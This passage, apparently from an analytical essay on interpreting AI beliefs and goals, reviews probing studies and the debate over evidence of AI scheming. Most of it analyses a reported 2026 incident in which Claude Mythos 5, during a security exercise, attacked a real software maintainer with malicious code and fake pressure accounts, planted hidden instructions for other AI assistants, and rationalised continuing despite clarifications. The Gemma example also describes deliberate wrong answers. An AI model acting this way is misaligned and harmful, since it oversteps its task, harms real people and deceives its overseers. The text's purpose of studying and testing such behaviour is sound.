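A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this by copying in activity from a run in which the goal or the model was in a different place. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the symbols of the maze or just before the answer. They therefore say the causal link has yet to be established. Li and colleagues established such a link in a simpler case in 2023, when they found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello had a representation of the board that affected its play.

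Even a map that guided every move would be better evidence of the model's beliefs than of its desires. A model trying to avoid the goal square would also need to represent where that square is. To find something like a desire, researchers could keep the maze the same, instruct the model to go sometimes to the goal and sometimes to the key, and look for a state that varies with its destination. If changing that state changed where the model went, this would be much better evidence of a goal than finding a representation of the goal square's location.

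David Chalmers (2025) proposes a more ambitious version of this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that researchers should try to read a system's attitudes to whole propositions from its internals. For example, they should try to find out whether a model believes that a key opens a door, doubts it, or wants it to be true, and not just whether the model is representing a key. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants and how probable it takes things to be. Existing methods, including probes, provide at best parts of such a record.

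In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) start instead from behaviour. Like Dennett and Davidson, they take the interpretationist view that a system has the beliefs and desires that make best sense of what it does. On this view, a thought log would be useful evidence, but only as far as it fitted the behaviour. Smith and colleagues similarly think that an explicit representation may be enough for a belief but isn't required. Interpreting behaviour and relying on the log would give conflicting answers if the log recorded a desire for the key but the model never went out of its way for one, however its circumstances changed.

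### The dispute over scheming

Researchers say an AI system is scheming if it deceives people to get round their checks and pursue goals they didn't intend. Much of the evidence comes from invented scenarios. In one that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, which gives it a chance to lie.

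In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace trained another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first believed Nim was making sentences. Then he studied the films and saw that Nim was mostly responding to prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who study scheming are also too quick to use human terms and rely too much on striking anecdotes. They recommend stating a hypothesis first and testing it against controls.

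Smith and colleagues give some support to this criticism. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, which makes its owner think it needs the toilet. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. The second explanation is more likely if it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. They make a similar point with a test of Gemma, a small Google model. The prompt said that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and told Gemma to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. A model that was trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

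However, they also think that when a model states an intention to deceive in its written reasoning, that generally settles the matter. Terrace had no such record of Nim's reasoning. But models don't always write down what influences them, so the absence of a stated intention to deceive is weak evidence of honesty.

One reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that an anecdote can be enough when the question is what a system might do. One serious act of sabotage shows that sabotage is possible, even though one lucky phrase doesn't show that a chimpanzee has grammar. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made this point in August 2026 about the attack described below. It couldn't say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, but thought there was reason enough for concern because the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". This is a good argument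 for taking precautions, though we can't infer from it which goals to attribute.

Newer studies have begun to add controls. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models in the role of research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They also measured whether the models could tell such a test from real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks on its Alignment Science Blog how much a compelling transcript should change our view. Its researchers chose their main cases from runs in which the model hadn't said it was in a test, and they admit that this is far from enough.

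### The attack by Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice network to find a hidden piece of data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI assistants. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

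During the attack, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether believing this explained its behaviour. On long tasks, software replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, removed the misleading words, and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the attack would affect real people and that it couldn't reach the flag because nothing in the practice network used the stranger's software. They let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or paused it to ask questions.

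Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which told the model to leave these people alone and undo what it had done to them. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which they found worrying, but the order stopped most of the attacks, whereas the information in the 16 clarifications had not stopped any.

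Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer wasn't real. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help, though it had learned nothing to justify this. The researchers had another Claude model review what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 runs. The reviewing model judged that the evidence went against Mythos 5's view in 18 runs and favoured it in one.

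They also addressed the complaint about anecdotes by testing eight models on 100 invented exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other models in 8% or fewer. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3%. However, Mythos 5.1 and other recent Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and they may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs.

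### What did it believe and want?

Suppose that Mythos 5 is rational. It gives the maintainer a probability *p* of being a real person, puts a cost *H* on harming a real person, and puts a value *V* on what the attack would achieve. It will attack if

V > p × H

The original attack is consistent with a model that cares about people but is almost sure the maintainer is simulated (high *H*, *p* near 0). It is equally consistent with a model that knows the maintainer is real but cares very little (low *H*, *p* of 1). The clarifications should distinguish these cases. If the model's answers show that *p* has risen close to 1 and it still attacks, then *V* must be greater than *H*. From the intentional stance, we would say the model believed the maintainer was real and wanted the flag more than it wanted to avoid harm.

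But one clarification said that the attack couldn't reach the flag. A rational model that believed this and wanted only the flag had nothing to gain by attacking. We could suppose that it ignored this clarification while believing the others, but if we choose beliefs to fit each action, we are treating it like the lectern. We can predict the results better with a simpler assumption, that Mythos 5 carries on with its current plan unless something forbids it. The summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model had a plan to carry on with. This explanation attributes to the model the goal of finishing the plan, without requiring a settled belief about whether the maintainer is real.

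Whether something is real can affect what Mythos 5 does, at least when it has just been told so bluntly. Anthropic studied a test in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository after someone had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Hints that its surroundings were real made it much more likely to say that they were (at one point the share rose from about 11% to 88%), but they didn't change how it acted. When a line in its latest results stated outright that it was dealing with the live internet and not a replica, it always abandoned its original way of uploading the package, and in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way instead. A model that only wanted to finish its plan would have had no reason to look for a simulated one.

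Someone who infers inner causes would ask which internal states produced the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning". Training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, though the researchers say their evidence for this is indirect. If they are right, the model's claim that the maintainer was simulated resulted from its drive to continue and wasn't a premise it acted on. This fits Anthropic's study, in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from that incident on its own and judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but this did little to guide its behaviour. Anthropic originally reported that its models attacked because they believed their targets were simulated, but now says it shouldn't have made such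 strong claims from what the models said they believed.

On the role-play reading, the model was playing a contestant because its instructions said it was an expert in a competition. The contestant wants the flag and assumes that everyone it meets is part of the game. When asked directly about harm, the model answers as the ordinary assistant, which doesn't make that assumption. This explains why the model's answers didn't match its actions, and why an order worked when information didn't, since players follow rules. It explains less well why the model kept playing the role after reading that the maintainer was real. If an actor fires a gun that he has just learned is loaded, we don't excuse him because he was playing a murderer. The role-play reading may show that Mythos 5 wouldn't have this goal outside a contest, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the goal during one.

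| Reading | Belief about the maintainer | Goal | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Unsettled, because its answers don't predict its actions | To finish the current plan unless something forbids it | It attacks just as often when the summary contains no plan |
| Inner causes | It has the information that the maintainer is real, but this doesn't guide the attack | To complete tasks, which biases its reasoning | Strengthening its internal representation of a real person stops the attack |
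| Role-play | The contestant thinks the maintainer is staged, and the assistant knows otherwise | The contestant's goal of winning | It attacks just as often after leaving the role |

The role-play reading is the easiest to test. Researchers could give the model the same summary and tools but describe the work as an ordinary security job, or, as Smith and colleagues did with Gemini, tell it to stop role-playing before it continues. They could also require the model to state on the project's website whether the maintainer is a real person before it can submit any code. If the model answered yes and submitted the code anyway, it would be difficult to explain its behaviour by a change of role.

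To test for momentum, researchers could give the model the summary with the facts intact but the list of next steps removed. Anthropic's results suggest removing the list would matter. A reminder to stay within the task made Mythos 5 stop at once in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Researchers could also offer an equally easy but harmless route to the flag. If the model took that route only when it had read that the maintainer was real, it must give some weight to harm.

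The test of inner causes is the hardest because it needs something like an entry in Chalmers's thought log. Researchers would have to find an internal state that is active when the model discusses real people in ordinary conversations but not when it discusses fictional ones, check whether it was active during the attack, and then strengthen it. Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity gave only weak signs that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. If the state was active while the model wrote that the maintainer was simulated, we would have good reason to doubt that statement. If strengthening the state also stopped the attack, the model's view of who was real would arguably count as a belief even by Davidson's causal standard. If nobody could find such a state, Fodor and Dennett would still disagree about whether the model had the belief.
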